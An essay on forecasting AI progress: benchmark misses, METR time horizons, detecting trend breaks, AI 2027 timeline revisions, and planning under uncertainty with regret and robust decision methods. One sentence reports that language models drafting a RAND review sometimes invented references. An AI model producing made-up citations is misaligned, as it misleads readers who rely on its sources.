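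Faulty measures explain some misses that look like errors about AI. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that bad questions had held scores down, since earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the questions. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Between them, models had still solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the faults didn't set a strict limit on scores, but they could account for much of the shortfall.

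The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April, so the answer was neither yes nor no. This was the only one of the fourteen questions whose outcome was not among the possible answers.

By the strict definition, between one and three of the misses had an unanticipated cause in AI research: MATH in 2022, perhaps the Olympiad, and perhaps Bio Anchors, if the extra computation used in answering questions counts as a new approach. This count is a poor guide to how common such developments are. Somebody has to think of a question before forecasters can answer it, so developments that nobody imagined rarely appear in a tournament. Forecasters can also score well despite failing to list a cause, and their scores would not reveal the omission.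 Steinhardt's omissions are known only because he published his reasons.

### How much the record can show

The questions are few, and they overlap heavily. In the tournament, multiplying together the probabilities each group gave to the four AI results makes the experts look 65 times better than the superforecasters. But faster-than-expected progress in language models affected all four results. If the four count as a single test, the experts look only about three times better.

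If every pair of *n* questions has the same correlation *r*, statisticians estimate that the set is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.7, four questions are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and forty are equivalent to 1.4. Another dozen tests of language models would therefore add very little, while questions about revenue, chip supply or regulation could add more.

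Several groups, using different methods, underestimated AI test scores between 2021 and 2026, and the main exceptions were people who already expected rapid progress. But accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

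More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters' probability will have been less than 1.1 times the experts' (99% against 91%).

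## Revising a forecast after a surprise

Most of the clear misses in the forecasting record were errors about pace. So when a result falls outside the range a forecaster gave, she has to ask whether the trend has changed, usually before she has enough data to be sure.

### A jump or a new rate

A forecaster should check the measurement first. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and rescored fourteen existing models (METR, 2026). GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster, mainly because the tasks had changed.

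If the measurement holds up, the surprise could be noise, a one-off jump or a new growth rate. Suppose the time horizon of AI models has doubled every seven months and should now be 100 minutes, but the newest model reaches 200. The table shows the time horizons, in minutes, that each explanation implies for later models.

| Explanation | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
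| Noise: the old trend continues | 135 | 181 | 328 |
| One-off jump: twice the old trend, same growth | 269 | 362 | 656 |
| New rate: doubling every four months | 336 | 566 | 1,600 |

If the surprise was a one-time jump and the trend still doubles every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold in the year after the jump, compared with 8-fold if it now doubles every four months. After three months, the two forecasts differ by only 25%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate. With errors that large, one new model's result could not distinguish a jump from a new rate for about a year. Results from several models would be better evidence, especially because METR tests them on the same tasks and some of the errors cancel.

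Older results can also help distinguish a jump from faster growth. If growth had switched to the faster rate about nine months ago, the horizon would have reached twice the old trend by now without a jump, and models released since the switch should have risen steadily further above that trend. If they stayed on the old trend until the latest release, a jump is more likely.

Suppose she considers a jump and a new rate equally likely, and single results are typically off by a factor of 1.5. A result of 500 minutes after six months raises the probability of a new rate only to 57%. A further result of 1,400 minutes after a year raises it to 88%. Until then she should keep both as separate branches, because their forecasts for next year average about 1,100 minutes, which neither explanation predicts. She may also want a branch for a jump followed by faster growth, since AI Impacts found that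 the two often occur together.

### Why past errors are a poor guide

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts fail. They separated random shocks from other sources of error, such as a wrong model, poor estimates, faulty data about the present, and changes in the process that generates the data. They concluded that these changes cause most of the large, repeated failures. The worst changes are what Hendry calls location shifts, in which the average level or growth rate moves. Even a crude model can forecast well until such a shift, when good models fail too.

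As with the Bank of England's fan charts, a band based on past errors does not cover a shift in the underlying trend. Suppose a measure has risen by 8 points a year, and results scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a 95% band extends about 3 points either side. If growth rises to 15 points a year, the measure leaves the band after about five months and keeps moving away. A longer record from before the shift would only have made a forecaster more confident in the old trend.

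Hendry recommends forecasts that adapt quickly after a shift. In this example, the forecaster could add the past year's growth to the latest result instead of the old 8 points. Her typical error for the year ahead would then be 3.7 points, whether or not the rate had changed. If she added the old 8 points, her typical error would be 2.1 points with no change and 7.3 points if growth had already risen to 15. Judged by average squared error, the adaptive forecast is better once she sees more than an 18% chance that the rate has changed, so she can switch to it before she is convinced of a trend break.

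### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), reported in March that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. That August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, METR published revised figures with three different doubling times, depending on the start date.

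| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the break came at the start of 2024, METR suspected it after fifteen months and had firmer evidence after two years. The 89-day figure may exaggerate the change, because choosing the start date after seeing the data can pick out a stretch that is steep by chance.

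The scale may also have contributed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes.

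Growth beyond that stretch was still fast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. Taking opposite ends of the two models' intervals gives a doubling time anywhere from two to thirteen months, so this comparison supports a faster trend but doesn't establish the rate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that claims about leaps and exponential growth depend on a measure with equal units, like a thermometer's, and that no AI measure has them.

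Estimates of how long the tasks take people are another source of error in the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect it.

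By May 2026 the leading models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Near such a limit, a jump, a new rate of progress and a slowdown can all look alike. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

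Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend is much slower on real research work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17.

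This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. Even so, they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The 50% horizon is also far below METR's, but its growth isn't much slower. A company deciding what it can leave to AI unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon.

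### Epoch's index and the British cyber tests

Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to date a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Establishing the break took about twenty months. By then, a forecast made in April 2024 that extended the old trend would have been about 12 points too low.

The timing fits the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. That could mean the acceleration was narrow, but WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models,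 too few to detect a change in trend reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human. In December 2025 it reported that this length was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By May 2026, within five months of publishing that estimate, the institute had noticed that its newest results were above the trend, although the faster growth may have begun earlier. Results from a few strong models aren't enough to tell whether cyber ability has jumped once or is now growing at a new rate.

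### What sped up at Anthropic

The most disputed break is at Anthropic, where METR researchers spent eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR detected this break within about a year, helped by results from models the public had not seen.

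Those unreleased models matter for deciding whether progress jumped once or moved to a faster rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but says the internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits new lines to METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with growth 1.63 times faster also fits well. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling in pace was a one-time gain.

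METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with research. It also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine the attribution properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

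*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such speedup, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

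The forecast depends on why progress sped up, even if everyone accepts the new rate. By dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's index now rises by 29 points a year, which implies that it rose by about 15 a year before. If Anthropic has caught up with a method OpenAI already used, a forecaster might expect another 29 points in each of the next two years. If AI is speeding up the research, each year's gain should exceed the last.

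A second break at OpenAI would count against nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, contain a hint of one. Mowshowitz discusses them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pretraining results began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

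### Adding a possibility after the fact

Sometimes a surprise reveals an explanation the forecaster had never considered. She can't use Bayes' rule to add it, because the rule only revises the probabilities of possibilities she has already defined.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, "reverse Bayesianism". When a new possibility appears, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them don't change. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to steady progress and 40% to a stall, then learns of a new training method and decides that it has a 20% chance of taking over. Steady progress falls to 48% and the stall to 32%, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. The rule does not specify how she should arrive at the 20%. If she had set aside some probability for unlisted developments, she would take the new possibility's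 share from that first.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the old ratio can be wrong after a discovery. Suppose she had given the stall 40 points, 30 of them because she feared that developers would run out of human-written text. The new method lets models learn from problems they practise on, which makes a shortage of text less harmful even if the method never becomes the main route. If she halves those 30 points, the ratio of steady progress to the stall becomes 60 to 25. If she keeps 20% on the new branch, steady progress gets 56% and the stall gets 24%.

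This example doesn't refute Karni and Vierø's rule, because the rule applies only to becoming aware of the method, and she also learned a fact about text shortages. But discoveries in AI rarely come without such facts, so the old ratios are a reasonable starting point that she should keep only after checking the reasons behind each branch.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts in public. Its 2025 model partly relied on extending METR's time horizons until they were long enough for AI to replace programmers. In some of its simulations, growth was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, infinitely many take

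*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table shows how long AI would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours).

| Horizon today | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 42 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 minutes | 65 months | 33 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was that the forecast depended far more on the assumed curve than on AI's current abilities. In the table, AI that starts out sixty times worse arrives only six months later if each doubling takes less time than the last, compared with two years later if doubling times stay the same. titotal saw little justification for the curve and argued that it fitted METR's past data badly. In METR's own comparison,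 on models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the assumed curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date, though this doesn't rule out a later bend in the trend.

The AI Futures Project's main argument for the curve is that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. A discussion of the December 2025 version on the project's blog includes a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose a person's work on a task improves by 10 points an hour, while AI starts 20 points ahead. If AI gains 5 points an hour, the person overtakes it after 4 hours. If it gains 9, the person needs 20 hours, and if it gains 10, the person never catches up, so steady improvement in AI produces an infinite horizon in this model.

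A reader trained in physics objected that neither line is straight, because extra time helps less and less and eventually stops helping. He also thought AI could surpass programmers without an infinite horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it, so a reliable ten-year horizon would exceed what any one person does. Chess programs became superhuman long ago and have kept improving without reaching infinity. If he is right, AI can surpass programmers while the trend stays exponential, but later than the shortening curve predicts.

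The dates have since moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median at the time of *AI 2027* was 2028. The later forecasts concern two milestones. The first is an automated coder, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers dispensable too.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast | Main reason given |
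|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | A smaller speed-up from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | New methods, with dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

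*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives enough detail about the April revision to separate its causes. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily from 1.5 hours, the faster rate brings the forecast forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by about another 6. Some of the faster rate came from METR's change of tasks, so part of the revision reflects a change in measurement, which the first step of the procedure checks for.

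In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of titotal's point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They listed two "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether such a horizon exists, and people disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential. They added two other ways to forecast a date, extrapolating the AI companies' revenue and, their preferred method, extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

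Three months later, Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This counted against the model, because even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later, because it implied slower growth than in most of those futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

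Filtering simulations is Bayes' rule in practice, so it can select the best of the futures that the model generates but can't add one that the model leaves out. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suggests, filtering on the assumption that AI research caused the speed-up keeps the wrong futures. The group also looked for faults in the model itself but reached no firm conclusion about why the forecast had been wrong.

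In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to roughly 75%. By November, the same group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings can both be true because they concern different measures, but extrapolating from only one gives a different date than extrapolating from only the other.

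Mowshowitz thinks the November revision was late and may have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why forecasters needed a few points on a graph to believe what the companies had been saying for months, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Under the adaptive rule, a forecaster could have started allowing for faster growth in the spring, when the evidence was weaker, and would have had less to revise in November.

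## Making decisions with the forecast

A forecast can lead to a bad plan even when its numbers are all correct. Suppose a government agency relies on the two-branch forecast, in which AI is equally likely to reach its target around 2029 or around 2045. The agency could prepare for early arrival by hiring inspectors and securing AI companies' computers now. It could prepare for late arrival by training researchers and negotiating treaties. It could aim to have everything ready for 2037, the mean date, or split its budget between early and late arrival. The table gives invented losses for each plan, including the cost of the preparations.

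| Plan | Loss if AI arrives early | Loss if AI arrives late | Expected loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Prepare for the mean date | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Split the effort | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Preparing for the mean date is the worst plan if early and late arrival are equally likely. If AI arrives early, most of the work is unfinished, and if it arrives late, the work is eight years out of date. Splitting preparation between the early and late dates loses less in both cases, so preparing for the mean date is never the best choice, whatever the odds.

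The agency needs only a rough probability to choose among the other plans. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected loss is 6 − 4*p* for early preparation, 1 + 9*p* for late preparation and 3 + *p* for splitting, so splitting is best when *p* is between 25% and 60%. Even if the true chance were 70%, splitting would lose 3.7 on average, only 0.5 more than early preparation.

Even if the agency did this calculation, a single bell curve could mislead it. Suppose the agency counts arrival by 2030 as early. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the two-branch forecast gives early arrival a 21% chance, so the agency would prepare for late arrival and expect a loss of 2.9. The two-branch forecast gives early arrival a 42% chance, which raises the expected loss from that plan to 4.8, compared with 3.4 for splitting.

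The agency also has to estimate the losses, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities. If the loss from early arrival were 40 with no preparation and 20 with half the preparation, instead of the 10 and 4 in the first table, splitting would be best only when the chance of early arrival was between 9% and 14%. Above 14%, the agency should prepare fully. A rough probability is enough in the first table because a half-sized effort still prevents most of the harm.

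### Regret and robust decision making

A plan's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best plan for what actually happened. If AI arrives early, the best plan loses 2 and splitting loses 4, so splitting has a regret of 2.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Prepare for the mean date | 7 | 3 | 7 |
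| Split the effort | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the agency chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is splitting. The rule doesn't require probabilities, so it also works with scenarios like those the Bank of England published in April 2026.

If an agency compares plans by their worst losses instead of their worst regrets, one branch can determine the decision. Suppose late arrival adds 10 to the loss under every plan, because a stall in AI research causes a recession. Every plan's worst loss then comes from the late branch, so the agency would prepare for late arrival. The regrets stay the same, because no plan avoids the extra loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes the worst-loss rule as often too conservative.

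Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose a reckless plan would gain 2 if AI arrives early and lose 30 if it arrives late. The best result in the early branch is now a gain of 2, so the largest regret from splitting rises from 2 to 6. The largest regret from preparing for early arrival is still 5, so the agency would switch to that plan, even though it would never choose the reckless one.

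In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each model but not across models with different structures. It then looks for the policy whose largest regret across those models is smallest. A forecaster could similarly average over dates within a branch and compare plans across branches.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a broader method from RAND called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan, model it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. They also routinely ask what a planner would have to believe to prefer another plan. The agency would prefer another plan only if it put the chance of early arrival below 25% or above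 60%.

RAND tested the method on a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had not allowed for climate change. It simulated the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's success in carrying it out. In about 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. These cases had three conditions in common: much less rain, less of the rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The plan did reasonably well unless all three occurred together.

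The researchers then kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That reduced the number of expensive cases from about 120 to 30. Adding more water recycling and storage reduced it to 25, and the agency adopted this version. Nobody had estimated how likely each set of assumptions was, so the 120 cases don't imply a 60% chance of failure.

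In another case, the method exposed an assumption that had determined the answer. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100% of the losses and found that renewal would save money under most assumptions.

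Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine a related rule called robust satisficing, under which a planner seeks a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They consider arguments for it from decision theory and voting theory. The result can depend on how analysts divide up the futures. Suppose the agency describes one version of early arrival and five of late arrival, and accepts a regret of at most 1. Preparing for late arrival is then acceptable in five of the six futures, and splitting is acceptable in none. If the agency accepts a regret of up to 2, splitting is acceptable in all six. A planner who avoids stating probabilities can still favour one branch by describing more versions of it.

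### Ord's case for a broad portfolio

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord also recommends preparing for both early and late arrival. He argues that a forecaster with a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be right. His own forecast has a median of 2038 for the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. In a later interview summarised by Wiblin, he kept the same median but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

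Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever plausible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to end, by which time it will probably be too late for anything except crude emergency measures.

He uses Kokotajlo's curve to show the problem with planning only for the most likely period. An official who planned only for the next presidential term, the most likely at 35%, would be unprepared for arrival in the current term, which has a 28% chance, and would miss the opportunities that come with a later date. Kokotajlo has since moved related forecasts earlier, so he would probably now put the chance of arrival in the current term above 28%.

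Ord thinks governments should put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may focus on early arrival too much. Some of the most useful work takes years to have an effect. For example, about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners, who are in high demand from governments. Ord also recommends relying less on today's powerful leaders and companies, and avoiding claims that would discredit people worried about AI if it arrived late.

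Ord uses writing a book as an example. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best option about half the time after accounting for transformative AI.

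The form of the forecast also matters for decisions. The table shows how much of its value a project started in 2026 would keep, assuming the project is worthless if AI arrives before its completion.

| Project | Two-branch forecast | Bell curve with the same mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 51% | 76% |
| Ten years | 49% | 55% |

Under the two-branch forecast, AI is very unlikely to arrive between 2031 and 2036, so extending a project from five years to ten adds almost no risk that AI will arrive before it finishes. If a five-year project is worth starting, a somewhat better ten-year project is probably worth choosing instead. Someone who saw only the bell curve would think the extra five years added much more risk.

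### Whether most people should prepare for early arrival

One critic agreed with much of Ord's essay but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, mainly because a given amount of work would make more difference if AI arrived early. In the critic's view, early arrival is more dangerous and gets less attention than it should, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The critic also expected work on early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work on late arrival would be if AI came early. The critic gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

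An example with invented numbers shows which of these points matter most. Suppose someone can choose between a quick project, which is useful even if AI arrives within five years, and a slow project, which is worth nothing if AI arrives by then and 12 if it arrives later.

| Value of the quick project | Chance of arrival within five years needed to prefer it |
|---|---|
| 10 if AI arrives early, 4 if late | 44% |
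| 10 if early, 8 if late | 29% |
| 20 if early, 4 if late | 29% |
| 20 if early, 8 if late | 17% |

The quick project is better in every row at the critic's 50%, but only in the last row at Ord's 20%. In that row, it has twice the effect if AI arrives early and is still useful if AI arrives late. The two estimates differ partly because they use different definitions, and AI could automate AI research before it could take over the world.

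Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts two points in favour of the claim that work has more leverage if AI arrives early, namely that this scenario is more neglected and carries a higher risk of an AI takeover. A forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that this case overlooks important considerations on the other side, including the expected value of the future. For example, preventing a takeover achieves less if the world would go badly afterwards anyway. The critic was most sympathetic to a related counterargument, that much of the work should aim to make the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. The critic was very uncertain but accepted neither part. Forethought calls its note rough, so it is better evidence that the question is open than that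 late arrival has more leverage.

A choice for one person also differs from a choice for a whole community, because each additional person on the same problem usually adds less. Suppose every doubling of the people working on a branch adds the same benefit, and the benefit is *L* times as large for early arrival. If early arrival has probability *p*, the best share of people to assign to it is

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

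If *L* is 2, the best share of people to put on early arrival is 33% with Ord's probability and 67% with the critic's, so both would support a mixed portfolio. With Ord's probability, the share exceeds half only if *L* is greater than 4.

Deciding how many people should prepare for AI to arrive early doesn't settle what they should do. Another commenter thought too many of them were trying to make AI safe and too few were trying to delay it. If AI arrives early, researchers have less time to solve the technical problems, so delaying it may be more useful.

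### RAND's advice on triggers

RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting gives similar advice to governments. Language models drafted most of its text under human direction, and Sarma and colleagues reviewed and revised the drafts. They report that the models sometimes invented references, which the team had to find and correct. The review summarises existing work and doesn't test its recommendations on new cases.

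Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to pay particular attention to serious possibilities that nobody has prepared for. They also want forecasts to be conditional on what decision-makers do. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a treaty would reduce it to 10% or leave it unchanged. The agency's loss table has the same limitation, because it uses the same chance of early arrival for every plan.

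Sarma and colleagues think governments should fund some things however quickly AI advances, including technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums. Other policies should depend on evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do in tests before companies release it, while they can base help for workers on changes in jobs and wages. But they would need to set up unemployment insurance and retraining in advance, because this takes years.

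They also recommend setting triggers, observable events that prompt planners to reassess. They suggest that planners reconsider a late date if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Later in the review, however, they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

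The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger only starts a review. But officials can easily ignore a review that commits them to nothing. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and reached other impressive milestones, but no single one has dramatically changed policy. A government could make such a review harder to ignore by deciding in advance who must meet, how soon, and which measures they must consider, while leaving their conclusions open.

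The second trigger also depends on information that AI companies hold. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track how much of their research AI does, in a standard format that they could later share. They acknowledge that competition and fear of regulation may discourage a company from doing this alone. They also think that if AI could arrive within a few years, annual assessments would be too slow, and they recommend monitoring many indicators frequently to detect discontinuities. Under the shortest timelines, they expect most of their proposals to come too late.

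### Preparing for developments nobody has listed

A trigger tied to a named indicator may miss a development that nobody has listed. An AI system could become much better at designing viruses without completing longer software projects or automating more AI research, in which case neither of RAND's triggers would be met. An indicator can also be discontinued. A government that had planned to act when OpenAI raised its rating for persuasion risk would never have received that signal, because OpenAI dropped the category in 2025.

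The water agency's trigger was more general because it depended on the gap between supply and demand. A new industry that used a lot of water could have set it off, as could a drought. Someone planning for AI could likewise watch for harm to people, sudden changes in what companies buy, or forecasts that keep failing.

For example, she could reassess whenever at least three of her last five 80% ranges miss. If her ranges are accurate and the results are independent, this happens by chance about 6% of the time. If an unlisted development makes her ranges miss 60% of the time, the chance rises to 68%. She doesn't need to know what has changed, but she needs frequent results on measures that the development affects. Breaks in AI trends have often taken a year or more to confirm, so she should start looking for the cause before she has proof.

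A reserve of money or staff can help with many kinds of surprise. Suppose holding one costs 1 and would reduce the loss from an unlisted development by 6. The reserve is worth holding if the residual, the probability of an unlisted development, is above about 17%. If the reserve would also save 0.5 in the listed branches, the threshold falls to about 9%. A planner with a residual of 10% would then hold the reserve, even though she can't say which development it would be needed for. She still has to guess how much it would help, and some developments might be too fast or too destructive for it to help at all.

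Choices that are easy to reverse have a similar advantage. Suppose a laboratory can buy equipment for 10 or rent it for 2.3 a year, which comes to 11.5 over five years. If there is an 8% chance each year that an unlisted development makes the equipment useless, and the laboratory can then stop renting, its expected rent is about 9.8, slightly less than the purchase price. If the yearly chance is 2%, the expected rent is about 11, and buying is cheaper on average.

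These precautions work best together. A planner who detects a change early can do little if she has already spent the whole budget or signed contracts she can't leave. Reserves and short contracts are less useful if she takes two years to notice the change. If AI's abilities change within a few weeks, even monthly monitoring may be too slow, and only protections already in place will help.
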